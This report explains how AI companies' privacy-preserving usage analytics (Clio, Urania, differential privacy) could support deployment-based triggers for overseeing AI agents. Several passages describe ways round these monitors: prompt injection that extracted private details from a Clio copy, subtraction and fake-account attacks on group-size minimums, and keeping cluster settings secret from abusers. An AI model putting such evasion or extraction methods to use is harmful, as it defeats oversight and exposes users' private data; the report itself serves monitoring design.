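# Privacy-preserving usage data as a basis for triggering responses to AI agents

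## What usage telemetry is and how it could trigger a response

Usage telemetry is the records a product generates about its own use, and the statistics people compute from those records. An AI company's log of customer requests is telemetry, and so is a monthly count of those requests. This report concerns telemetry about AI agents, which are AI systems with tools that let them act, for example by running code, browsing the web, sending messages or moving money. That definition follows *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of agent use by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

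Most safeguards for advanced AI depend on how a developer built a model or on what the model can do in a test. Some researchers want further safeguards that start when people use agents in certain ways or at a certain scale. The basic reason, given in *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), is that tests before release miss what users and businesses add afterwards, such as new tools, extra training or software that chains a model's answers together in pursuit of a goal. Evidence of real use is mostly in company logs, mixed with private conversations and business secrets. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024) calls policymakers' resulting ignorance the "use case information gap".

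### Who holds a record of one agent's work

A hypothetical furniture maker uses a bookkeeping agent to pay its suppliers. A clerk uploads an invoice for €4,200 of timber and tells the agent to pay it if it matches the order. The agent opens the invoice, looks up the order, checks the supplier's bank details, instructs the bank, updates the ledger and emails the supplier. Each of these six actions is a tool call, meaning that the model produces a request naming a tool and its inputs, and the surrounding software carries it out. Everything from the clerk's instruction to the email makes up one session.

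The furniture maker bought this agent from a bookkeeping software firm. That firm is the deployer, a business that builds a product or agent on someone else's model. The provider is the company that runs the model. The deployer's software sends requests to the provider through an interface called an API. After each step, the software sends a new request with the history of the task so far, and the model answers with the next tool call. Processing one invoice therefore leaves traces in several places, and no single party holds all of them.

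| Party | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk's laptop | The invoice, the instruction and whatever the product displays | The traffic between deployer and provider, and often the name of the model |
| Deployer | The full session in order, the customer's identity, any approval given inside the product | Events at the bank beyond what the bank reports back |
| Cloud or routing service | The deployer's account and the time, size and destination of each request; the content too, if it can read the traffic | Steps that take another route, such as the instruction to the bank |
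| Provider | The text of each request and the model's answer, including the payment instruction | Usually the clerk's identity, a dependable link between requests, and proof that money moved |
| Bank | The payment, the accounts, the time, and whether the payment cleared | The clerk's instruction, the invoice check, and often the fact that an agent was involved |
| Government | Tax filings and whatever reports the law requires | Nearly everything about the agent |

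The provider sees less than most people expect. Anthropic reported that it had no reliable way to group separate API requests into sessions, so it studied tool calls one at a time. It could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered went through, and it believed that many apparent data thefts were security tests. It could follow entire sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent, because there it is both provider and deployer. In the invoice case, the provider would see an order to pay €4,200 and perhaps a later message that the bank had accepted it, but a test with fake money could produce the same message. If a finance director approved every payment in a separate system, the provider's logs would not show those approvals.

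Even the full text of a conversation may not show the user's purpose. Nicholas gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot to write an email requesting payment of an unpaid bill, which could be for a phishing scam or an awkward but honest conversation.

When a cloud company hosts the model, it takes the provider's place in the table, and the firm that trained the model may see little of the usage data. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, pointed out that these hosts receive usage data while their customers expect confidentiality. If the furniture maker ran a downloadable model on its own server, there would be no outside provider or cloud service to ask for the data. Stein and colleagues thought it would be difficult to collect data from many such small hosts.

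The bank sees only what concerns its own service. Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers, such as a label in the request, so that a bank could tell an agent's payment from a person's. Governments would have to request usage data, and the figures that Stein and colleagues suggested they ask for come from different sources. Model hosts usually have the number of users and the volume of use by industry, while application developers usually have the purpose of a request and the degree of tool use.

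### The four parts of a deployment-based trigger

A deployment-based trigger is a rule that starts a response when a measure of real-world use crosses a set level. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a value and subjects whoever exceeds the value to more scrutiny. This definition is not specific enough for agent use, because no public source provides the quantity. A workable rule has to specify the indicator, the level, the data source and the response.

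Here is an invented trigger with all four.

- Indicator: the share of tool calls in a calendar quarter whose effects neither the user nor the deployer can undo within a day.
- Level: more than 2 per cent in two consecutive quarters.
- Data source: a random sample of one million tool calls from the provider's API traffic. An automated classifier labels each call, and the provider reports the classifier's error rate.
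- Response: within 90 days, the provider files a risk assessment with a regulator and requires its deployers to obtain a person's approval before any agent makes a payment or deletes records.

Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of the tool calls in a sample of 998,481 from late 2025 and early 2026, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible. Crossing the invented level would take about 20,000 such calls in a sample of the same size.

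The choice of indicator matters at least as much as the level. In the invoice session, two of the six actions, the payment and the email, are irreversible. If the same sample also includes a coding session of 94 file edits, the irreversible share falls to 2 in 100, which no longer exceeds the level, although the same amount of money has moved. A regulator who cares about total harm might prefer to count irreversible actions rather than measure their share.

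A capability-based trigger has the same structure, but its indicator is a test result. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing severe risks, included such a rule in the version in force before February 2026. Once a model crossed a threshold for AI research ability, the company had to write a case identifying the main risks from a model that pursues the wrong goals, and explain how it had reduced them. The rule applied even if nobody outside the company was using the model. Capability-based triggers therefore have a major advantage, because they can prompt a response before anyone is exposed and they require no customer data.

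The weakness of a trigger based on capability tests is that people do not always let a model do all it can, and their habits change between releases. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, only about one turn in a thousand ran longer than 42 minutes before the agent stopped. The first figure measures task difficulty and the second elapsed time, and Anthropic warned against comparing them directly. The trend in those longest turns is better evidence. Their length nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, and it rose smoothly across model releases before falling somewhat. Tests that evaluators run at each release would not detect this change. A deployment-based trigger could, but only after the use had happened and only if someone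 had examined customers' traffic.

### Whether any rule works this way now

As of early December 2026, no law or published company framework appears to tie a duty to a measured amount of agent activity. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the Act with a revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice, and found that none of the three addresses inference, the running of a model after training. Three instruments are a small sample, but company frameworks are similar. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie stronger controls to capability thresholds, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 to add published safety roadmaps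 and reports on the risk from all its deployed models, but no level of use triggers these reports.

In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on advanced AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as centring on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A single incident triggers the duty to report, so nobody has to measure overall use.

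*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) suggests that a new risk assessment could begin when a company uses a system for tasks on a predetermined list, or when incident reports form a worrying pattern. In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

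The nearest existing case is the EU's Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. In *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission announced on 31 August that ChatGPT had declared a figure above that threshold. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing systemic risks to minors, elections and public security. This case has all four parts of a trigger: an indicator (monthly users), a level (45 million), a source (the company's own declaration, which outsiders may struggle to check) and a response (the extra duties).

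However, the rule counts people, and only some of them. According to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), the declared 159.1 million are users of ChatGPT's search function, "only a slice" of its EU user base. Even a full count of users would give little information about agents, because an agent that makes ten thousand payments for one clerk adds at most one user.

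The AI Act also includes a user count. When the Commission decides whether to designate a model as a systemic risk, it must consider the model's reach, and the Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's research service, describes how a fuller version might work. Each month, providers would report how many users had sent more than a set number of requests to each model, and an authority would add up the reports and compare the total with a threshold. This would not require knowing what users asked for. Because one API customer can represent many people, as the bookkeeping firm would here, the scheme would also collect counts from whoever runs the interface those people use.

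The European Commission comes closer to describing agents in its guidance that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive for designation. But the Act lists those factors among benchmarks and evaluations of capability, so they concern what a model can do with tools and don't measure how often anyone uses it that way. Financial regulation offers a better precedent. Chan and colleagues cite the US futures regulator, which collects identifying information on traders whose transactions exceed a specified threshold.

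### Keeping, analysing and publishing

Any trigger built on agent use has a privacy cost, and arguments about it often run three separate costs together.

Storing the logs creates a privacy risk even if nobody ever opens them. For as long as the provider keeps them, a thief, a court order or a curious employee could expose the furniture maker's suppliers and bank details. Some business customers therefore negotiate zero data retention, a contract under which the provider does not store their requests and responses. Terms vary, and Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that Google's no-logging option still kept logs for 72 hours.

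Analysis means that a person or a program draws conclusions from the records, for instance that the furniture maker has begun to pay late. It does not require storage. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter in a messaging app, which can delete a harmful message immediately without anyone keeping the chat. A provider that promises not to store requests may therefore still use software to read them, and some of the no-logging offers that Chan and colleagues found came with real-time monitoring for abuse. Automated analysis can be done without a person reading customers' data. Anthropic used its tool Clio to summarise usage this way, but its researchers were less certain of the results because they could not check the labels against the underlying conversations.

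Published figures can expose the people or firms behind them. A total for all payments reveals almost nothing, but a figure for agents that pay timber suppliers on behalf of Estonian furniture makers might describe a single firm. Stein and colleagues observe that breakdowns by industry can also show competitors where a market is open. Companies can withhold figures for small groups, or apply differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record or person can change the published figures. Both measures protect the published figures but not the stored logs.

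The hypothetical 2 per cent trigger requires analysis, but the results need not be published if the provider reports to the regulator in confidence. The provider could even avoid lasting storage, because a classifier could label each tool call as it passed, add one to a counter and discard the text. Nobody could then check later whether the classifier had labelled the timber payment correctly.

People who weigh these drawbacks differently hold four views. The first is that AI companies should measure agent use in their own logs, under privacy protections they test in practice, and publish the totals. The second is that published figures are acceptable only with a mathematical guarantee that limits what they can reveal about any one person. The third is that governments should obtain usage figures by law, because otherwise companies decide what everyone else gets to know. The fourth is that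 companies should keep fewer records of what people do with AI, even if that makes some triggers impossible to run.

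## The case for letting AI companies measure use and publish totals

Providers hold more records of agent use than anyone else, so the simplest way to get figures for a trigger is to have providers count. If a provider analyses its logs where they are stored, nobody has to make a second copy that a regulator must protect. Regulators already rely on company counts, as the European Commission did when it designated ChatGPT.

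*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic measures use while protecting privacy. It explains that people tell chatbots about private and business matters, and that human reviewers would face repetitive, sometimes distressing material and could never keep up with millions of messages a day. So an AI model reads the conversations, and staff see only descriptions of large groups of them. Anthropic's shorter announcement, also titled *Clio* (2024), compares the result to Google Trends, which shows how popular a search is without showing who typed it.

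Companies can also publish quickly. OpenAI says its usage statistics, called Signals, are meant to give people timely evidence so that they can base decisions on facts rather than guesswork. Its update of 26 October 2026 covered messages sent as late as September (OpenAI, *Signals individual data*, 2026). Anthropic (2026) published figures for November 2025 in mid-January 2026, in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Before a regulator could do the same, it would need the legal power to demand records, a common format for them and staff who could analyse them.

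Measuring use could also reveal activities that nobody expected. A regulator designing a form can ask only about activities it has thought of, but Tamkin and colleagues designed Clio to find groups of similar conversations without a preset list of categories.

### How Clio turns conversations into statistics

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. The steps below come from the 2024 version, for which Tamkin and colleagues published most of the models' instructions.

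Suppose Maret, who owns the furniture maker from the earlier example, opens a personal Claude.ai account and asks for a letter to Jaan at Seven Pines Timber. She wants 30 more days to pay a €4,200 invoice because a hotel has cancelled its order for chairs. Claude drafts the letter, she asks for a warmer tone, and Claude revises it.

Clio begins with facet extraction, which means answering a set of questions about every conversation in a random sample. An ordinary program can answer some of them, such as how many turns the conversation had. For others, Clio sends the text to a small, cheap model, which in 2024 was Claude 3 Haiku. If asked what Maret wanted overall, the model might answer that she wanted to draft a letter asking a supplier for more time to pay an invoice. The model's instructions limit this answer to two sentences and forbid names and other proper nouns.

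A separate language model embeds that answer, which means it converts the answer into a list of 768 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The list for Maret's answer is close to the list for an answer about a café asking its landlord for a later rent date, and far from the list for one about a trigonometry problem.

An algorithm called k-means clustering then divides these points into k groups. It starts with k centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until the groups settle. Anthropic adjusts k to the size of the sample, and it can be in the many thousands. A larger k makes the groups narrower, so Maret's letter might be in a group about late payments rather than one containing business correspondence of every kind. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because abusers could learn from them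 how much coordinated activity could go on before it formed its own cluster.

A more capable model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describes each cluster. It receives 50 random answers from the cluster and the 50 closest answers from outside, so that it can tell what sets the cluster apart. It writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words, perhaps "Draft letters asking suppliers for more time to pay".

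A large sample yields thousands of such names, and Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It embeds the names, groups them into neighbourhoods of about 40, and has the model propose broader categories for each neighbourhood. The model then merges duplicates, assigns each cluster to the category that fits best, and renames the categories to match their contents. The number of clusters shrinks by roughly the same ratio at each level, so a three-level hierarchy with 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 categories at the top has about 100 in the middle.

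An analyst sees the cluster on a map or in a tree, along with its share of the sample and a breakdown by language. Maret's letter might end up under business strategy and operations, and no employee would have read it. That cluster made up nearly 6 per cent of one million conversations from October 2024, or just under 60,000.

That share also depends on how Anthropic draws the sample. For some studies it picked conversations at random, which gives each conversation equal weight. For others it picked individual model outputs and kept one per conversation, which favours long conversations. The choice would matter a lot for agents, because a single session can contain hundreds of outputs.

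### The four privacy layers

Tamkin and colleagues count as private anything that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation, such as a business with 15 employees, so Maret's firm is protected as well as Maret. Clio has four layers of protection, and an example of a mistake shows what each can do. Suppose the summarising model mistakenly writes that an Estonian furniture maker wants more time to pay after losing a hotel order.

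In that case, the instruction to omit private details has already failed. Models usually follow such instructions, but this one might not have detected that a country, a trade and a lost order could together identify one firm.

The aggregation minimum then discards any cluster with too few accounts or too few conversations. It has to count both because one person could write 500 similar letters. If the faulty answer formed a cluster with a few others, the minimum would remove it. More probably, k-means would group it with a thousand ordinary letters about late payment, and the minimum would not remove it. Tamkin and colleagues did not give the number. Willison's independent summary, *Clio* (2024), reported a goal of at least 1,000 users per cluster, while *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a later study of attacks on the tool, uses a minimum of 50 conversations as its example.

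When Claude 3.5 Sonnet describes the cluster, it receives a second instruction to leave out private information. Sampling also happens to help somewhat, because in a cluster of 1,000 conversations, the 50 answers drawn from inside the cluster would include the faulty answer only 5 per cent of the time.

Finally, an auditing model scores the cluster's name and description from 1 to 5 before an analyst sees them. A score of 1 means the text could identify an individual, 2 an organisation or community, and 3 a group of a few thousand people, while a score of 5 means it contains no identifying details. Tamkin and colleagues treat 3 and above as acceptable. A cluster called "Help Estonian furniture maker that lost hotel order" should score 2 at most and so be removed.

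These protections are all heuristic. Tamkin and colleagues found formal guarantees such as differential privacy difficult to apply to a tool that writes free text, so they relied on several imperfect layers to compensate for one another's failures. They acknowledge that the layers might fail together, which seems a real possibility. The aggregation minimum is simple arithmetic, but the other three layers depend on a Claude model's judgement of what is private, and in 2024 the same model both wrote the cluster descriptions and audited them.

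### What the 2024 tests measured

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on conversations whose topics they already knew. They chose 20 broad topics, generated narrower subjects within each, and had Claude write 19,476 conversations spread evenly over 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without being given the topics. A model then matched each cluster to one of the 20 topics, which placed 94 per cent of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. Accuracy was lowest in Georgian, at just under 93 per cent.

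On another 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84 per cent, so about one conversation in six went to the wrong category. This result is the more relevant one for designing a safety trigger. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which also made the test conversations worse, and partly to overlap between the 18 categories.

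Staff also checked 200 summaries of real conversations by hand and judged 96 per cent of them accurate. Most of the inaccurate ones left out some of the user's requests, and they summarised long conversations about several things, as many agent sessions are.

The auditing model scored text for privacy at three stages. It found private information in about 10 per cent of raw conversations and about 1.5 per cent of individual summaries. Almost all the cluster descriptions scored 5, a few scored 4, and none scored 3 or below. The team also tested the model on 1,237 examples, about half of which contained invented private details, and it classified 98 per cent correctly.

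Finding no leaks is encouraging, but the strength of that evidence depends on the number of clusters, which Tamkin and colleagues did not report. They describe the sample as 5,000 conversations, although their list of experiments gives 25,000. At 100 conversations per cluster, the size they assume when estimating costs, 5,000 conversations would make 50 clusters. If 5 per cent of all clusters contained a leak, a sample of 50 would still show no leaks about 8 per cent of the time. With 25,000 conversations and 250 clusters, a leak rate of 1 per cent would go undetected about as often. The auditor is also Clio's last layer of protection, so any kind of detail it fails to recognise would get past both the filter and the test.

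The tests also measured only accidental leaks, not what a determined attacker could extract, which *CLIOPATRA* later investigated. They covered only Free and Pro accounts on Claude.ai. Anthropic left out Team, Enterprise and API customers, so the sample contained nothing resembling the bookkeeping agent's traffic.

Clio also looks for patterns across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that it is not useful for finding rare behaviour and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. The invented trigger from the previous section depends on irreversible tool calls, which are rare. Suppose a classifier caught all of them but also mislabelled 1 per cent of other calls. A true rate of 0.8 per cent would then appear as nearly 1.8 per cent, just short of the trigger's 2 per cent level. An accuracy of 94 per cent on 20 broad topics gives little reason to expect an error rate as low as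 1 per cent.

Cost is not a serious obstacle for a large provider. Tamkin and colleagues estimated $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, or about a twentieth of a cent each, and $45.00 of that pays for the model that reads and summarises them. The estimate omits the audit and assumes conversations of 1,000 tokens (a token is often a word or part of one). Agent sessions can be far longer, but at the same prices, 100,000 sessions of 100,000 tokens each would cost about $2,500.

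### How enforcement differs from research

In its help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, Anthropic promises that employees who use Clio for research get no access to raw conversations. The company uses a different version to enforce its rules. Tamkin and colleagues explain that this version drops the aggregation minimums and the audit, and that a small number of authorised staff can trace a result to an account. If a cluster looks suspicious, they can read the conversations that Anthropic's systems have flagged. This version also covers some API traffic, but not that of certain customers with zero data retention.

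Some abuse is visible only when someone examines many accounts together. In 2024, Anthropic's Clio system found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke a rule by itself, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. Anthropic used a similar method to find people reselling access to Claude. It did not ban anyone automatically based on Clio's results, so a person made the decision in these cases.

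Enforcement staff also use Clio to find mistakes in Anthropic's other safety classifiers. Those classifiers had wrongly flagged job seekers who asked for help with their own CVs, and had missed some translations of sexually explicit text.

Anthropic came closest to a deployment-based trigger in October 2024, when it released a model that could operate a computer desktop. Staff ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude did so, then refined their safety measures and acted against accounts that had broken the rules. Real use of an agent prompted this response, but Tamkin and colleagues describe no level of use that would have required it, and outsiders learned about it only because Anthropic chose to tell them.

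How much a trigger reduces privacy therefore depends on the response. A provider can tell a regulator, without naming any customer, that irreversible actions have passed 2 per cent of tool calls. But if it must then restrict the deployers behind the increase, which is enforcement, it needs records that lead back to them. Measurement and enforcement are also not entirely separate. In describing a pilot that let outside researchers use the tool, Anthropic (2026) said that it passes the aggregated data to its Safeguards team if a research run turns up violations.

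Enforcement also puts pressure on providers to keep records, because staff cannot connect today's request with last week's if the provider has deleted both. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic required business customers who wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of retention. It has since moved to soften that rule.

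OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) proposes a different solution. The customer keeps the content on its own servers, or OpenAI stores it in encrypted form while the customer holds the keys. Automated systems look for misuse across related requests and send OpenAI only the type of problem and its severity. OpenAI was testing this with early customers in August 2026. A similar system could in principle send a count of irreversible actions, although OpenAI has not proposed that.

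### Comparable work at other companies

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google also have models label conversations so that staff don't have to read them. Unlike Clio, OpenAI's Signals uses fixed categories. OpenAI's documentation for the first version describes a sample of 100,000 messages a month from adults with consumer accounts. Software removes identifying details, classifiers assign each message to categories such as writing or technical help, and OpenAI adds random noise to the results to satisfy a form of differential privacy. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) offers the data for anyone to reuse, alongside separate figures on businesses, including their agentic work.

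*It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, classified 37.5 million conversations with the company's Copilot assistant by topic and by what the user wanted to do. It excluded users signed in with commercial or educational accounts. Microsoft separately analyzed more than 100,000 Microsoft 365 Copilot chats to study workplace use, according to PC Gamer's *Using 'trillions of anonymised productivity signals'*.

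Google's method is the most similar to Clio. For *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) removed identifying details from about 14.65 million interactions, had a model summarise each one, clustered the summaries and summarised the clusters. They then matched the clusters to official lists of occupations and household activities. The interactions came from two weeks in April 2026, and the report appeared in July.

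| Source | Sample | Published figures | Business use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues (Anthropic) | 1 million Claude.ai conversations, October 2024 | Shares of conversations | Excluded |
| OpenAI | 100,000 ChatGPT messages a month, from July 2024 | Shares and ranks, with noise | Excluded; separate data since |
| Costa-Gomes and colleagues (Microsoft) | 37.5 million Copilot conversations, January to September 2025 | Ranks | Excluded |
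| Iscenko and colleagues (Google) | 14.65 million interactions, April 2026 | Mostly shares | Content of paid API requests unavailable |

The companies have no common minimum size for the groups they report on. Google's ATLAS dropped clusters with fewer than 10 users, while *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, reported only aggregates over more than 200. A cluster of 50 furniture makers would appear in Google's figures but not in Microsoft's.

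Not all companies rely on heuristic protection alone. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) applied differential privacy to 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making and editing images, and also removed clusters with fewer than 50 conversations.

The main weakness of this work for agents is that most of it describes people chatting with an assistant. Google could count paid API requests by country but had no access to their content, and ATLAS leaves out the company's agentic coding products. Anthropic has widened its coverage since 2024, and its January 2026 report includes API traffic.

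### Why companies publish less than they could

Competition is one reason a provider may withhold usage data even when publication would serve the public, since rivals could learn about its customers from it. Tamkin and colleagues wrote that publishing Claude's most common uses could hurt Anthropic commercially, and Anthropic published them anyway. That counts in favour of voluntary publication, but a company with more to lose could decide not to publish.

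Companies may also worry about how their users will react. Tamkin and colleagues accept that some people will find a tool like Clio invasive however well it protects them, and that this could erode trust in AI assistants. They responded by disclosing how Clio works.

Companies seldom publish totals, and usually give shares or ranks instead. Because these don't show volume, they reveal little about a company's growth and cannot support a trigger based on total harm. If a provider's traffic grew tenfold while irreversible actions stayed at 0.8 per cent of tool calls, the published share would not change. Ranks are worse, because a topic can stay in first place while its traffic doubles or halves. A trigger based on total harm would need volumes, which competitors would also like to see.

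Companies also choose what to ask, and Anthropic concedes that studies by AI companies often answer their own questions rather than those of outside researchers. An analyst using Anthropic Insights writes a question, and Claude answers it for every conversation. A badly phrased question can sort conversations into misleading categories, so Anthropic's own teams revise theirs over several weeks. In a trigger, the question would define what counts as an irreversible action. A company that wrote its own definition could make it slightly narrower, keep the figure below 2 per cent and avoid the extra duties.

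## The case for a mathematical privacy guarantee

Three of Clio's four privacy layers work only if a language model recognises private details and leaves them out. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *URANIA* that nobody can state exactly what such a system guarantees, because its protection depends on how a particular model responds to a particular instruction and may change when the company replaces the model. Urania, the tool they built at Google, also summarises chatbot use, but its protection does not depend on the model following privacy instructions.

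*A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) adds that this protects against prompt injection, in which someone plants text that a model wrongly treats as instructions. *CLIOPATRA* later used prompt injection to extract private details from a copy of Clio.

### From k-anonymity to differential privacy

K-anonymity is an older and simpler standard. A dataset is k-anonymous if each person's identifying details match those of at least k − 1 others. For published statistics, this usually means the publisher releases a figure only if at least k people contributed to it. Liu and colleagues describe Clio's protection as loosely based on this idea.

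A minimum group size does not stop anyone from subtracting one figure from another. Suppose the minimum, k, is 50, and a provider reports that agents at 51 Estonian furniture makers made 900 late payments. It then publishes a revised figure without Maret's firm, showing 860 late payments at 50 firms. Both figures satisfy the minimum, but together they show that her firm made 40. Fabricated records can also make a group look larger than it is, as Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*. Someone who creates accounts for 49 fake furniture makers can meet the minimum with a group in which Maret's firm is the only real one.

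Differential privacy instead limits how much the published result can depend on any one record. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that only one of them includes Maret's conversation. Let M be the procedure that turns a dataset into published results, using some randomness. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

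Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e<sup>ε</sup>, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The allowance covers very unlikely failures, and researchers often set it around one in a million.

The formula limits what an outsider can learn. Suppose a competitor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Maret's conversation is in the data. If δ is zero and ε is 0.04, no published result can raise that belief above 51 per cent. With an ε of 1 the limit is 73 per cent, and with an ε of 5 it is over 99 per cent. These limits hold whatever else the competitor knows and however many fake accounts it creates.

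Knop and Liu explain two properties that make the definition practical. Post-processing means that once a result satisfies differential privacy, nothing computed from it alone can weaken the guarantee. Composition means that the privacy losses from separate analyses add up, so two analyses of the same data with an ε of 1 each have a combined ε of 2. For this reason, researchers call ε a privacy budget.

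### How Urania writes a summary

Urania begins much as Clio does, by summarising Maret's conversation (in one sentence of up to 20 words) and embedding the summary. This step has no mathematical protection, but none of its output leaves the system.

Urania then groups similar conversations. In ordinary k-means clustering, an unusual conversation can pull a cluster's centre towards itself, so Urania uses a randomised version in which one conversation has only a limited effect on the centres. This version releases the centres but not which cluster each conversation belongs to, because that would reveal private information.

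For each cluster, Urania adds random noise to the number of conversations and drops the cluster if the noisy number is below a minimum. Occasionally an empty cluster passes by chance, and Urania gives it random keywords.

Urania's next step replaces Clio's instruction to omit private details with a fixed list of about 200 keywords. A model picks up to five keywords for each conversation sampled from a cluster. For Maret's letter, it might pick "invoice" and "business correspondence". If the model ignored its instructions and returned her name or the hotel's, Urania would not count it, because neither is on the list.

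Urania counts how often each keyword was chosen in each cluster, adds noise to every count, and keeps the keywords with the highest noisy counts. A model then writes the cluster's name and a two-sentence description from those keywords alone, without access to the conversations, so by the post-processing property this step adds no privacy loss.

The keyword list must also protect privacy. Liu and colleagues built one version from public conversations. For other versions, they took terms from the private data but kept only those that appeared in enough conversations.

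The formal theorem of Liu and colleagues covers the privacy budgets of the last three steps. The first step, building a keyword list from the private data, adds its own budget. At two of the settings they tested, the budgets add up as follows.

| | "High privacy" | "Very low privacy" |
|---|---|---|
| ε for building the keyword list | 1 | 1 |
| ε for clustering | 2 | 10 |
| ε for cluster sizes | 1 | 1 |
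| ε for keyword counts | 1 | 5 |
| Total ε | 5 | 17 |
| Clusters produced | about 300 | about 3,700 |
| Share of topics recovered | 7.8% | 72.3% |

The keyword counts cost the same however many clusters there are, because each conversation belongs to only one.

These totals are high. An ε of 5 allows one conversation to make a result 148 times as likely, and an ε of 17 allows a factor of about 24 million. But these are worst-case figures, and real attacks may achieve much less. *CLIOPATRA* tested its attack on a deliberately weakened version of Urania with an ε of 25. Depending on the model, 15 to 51 per cent of the diseases the attack reported were correct, compared with 100 per cent against the copy of Clio. Noise sometimes put an unrelated disease into the summary, so the attacker could no longer trust the results.

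### How its summaries compared with Clio's

Anthropic has not released Clio's code, so Liu and colleagues wrote a simplified version without formal protection and ran it and Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They treated the simplified Clio's topics as the correct answer and measured the share that Urania recovered. With all the noise turned off, Urania recovered 90.7 per cent.

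When Liu and colleagues moved from the weakest privacy setting to the next, the number of summaries fell by 11 per cent, but the share of topics recovered fell by 36 per cent. They suspect that the private clustering leaves out certain kinds of conversation, though they could not tell which.

A language model comparing pairs of summaries nevertheless chose Urania's in 62 to 70 per cent of cases. This is weak evidence of quality, because when the model scored each summary separately from 1 to 5, both tools averaged below 1.4. Liu and colleagues also give examples where Urania's summary is plainly worse. In one, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The simplified Clio filed this under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

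Knop and Liu also tested privacy. In half of 200 runs, they hid one sensitive medical conversation among 99 harmless ones, then tried to detect it from the summaries. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, the attack scored 0.58 against the simplified Clio and 0.53 against Urania. They consider this evidence that Urania's protection is significantly stronger. But with 200 runs, chance alone would typically move each score by about 0.04, so the experiment is only weak evidence of a difference between the two tools. The case for Urania rests on its proof and on *CLIOPATRA*'s stronger attack.

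### How much noise an agent count needs

A trigger needs a number rather than a summary, which simplifies the problem. Suppose a provider publishes the number of irreversible actions that agents took in a quarter, counting at most 1,000 per user. Removing one user can then change the total by at most 1,000.

The standard method adds a random number from a Laplace distribution to the true total. The probability density of a number x is proportional to e<sup>−|x|/b</sup>, where b is the largest possible effect of one user on the total, divided by ε. If that effect is 1,000, one user can change the density of any published figure by a factor of at most e<sup>1,000/b</sup>, which equals e<sup>ε</sup>, as the definition requires. Urania uses a whole-number version of this method for its cluster sizes and keyword counts.

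With an ε of 1, b is 1,000. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 times b, or about 1,414. That is about 12 per cent of a count of 12,000 but about 0.1 per cent of 1.2 million. The noise depends on the cap and ε, not on the size of the total. A large provider could therefore publish an accurate national total with strong protection, but a breakdown for timber firms in Estonia would be mostly noise.

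When the true count is near the threshold for a response, noise can cause a false alarm. If the threshold was 20,000 irreversible actions and the true count was 18,000, noise would push the published count over the threshold about 7 per cent of the time. A regulator could avoid this by privately comparing the exact count with the threshold. But the response would be visible, and in principle one user's actions could decide whether it happened, so it could reveal information about that user. If the regulator used the noisy count instead, the decision would keep that count's privacy guarantee, because post-processing does not weaken it.

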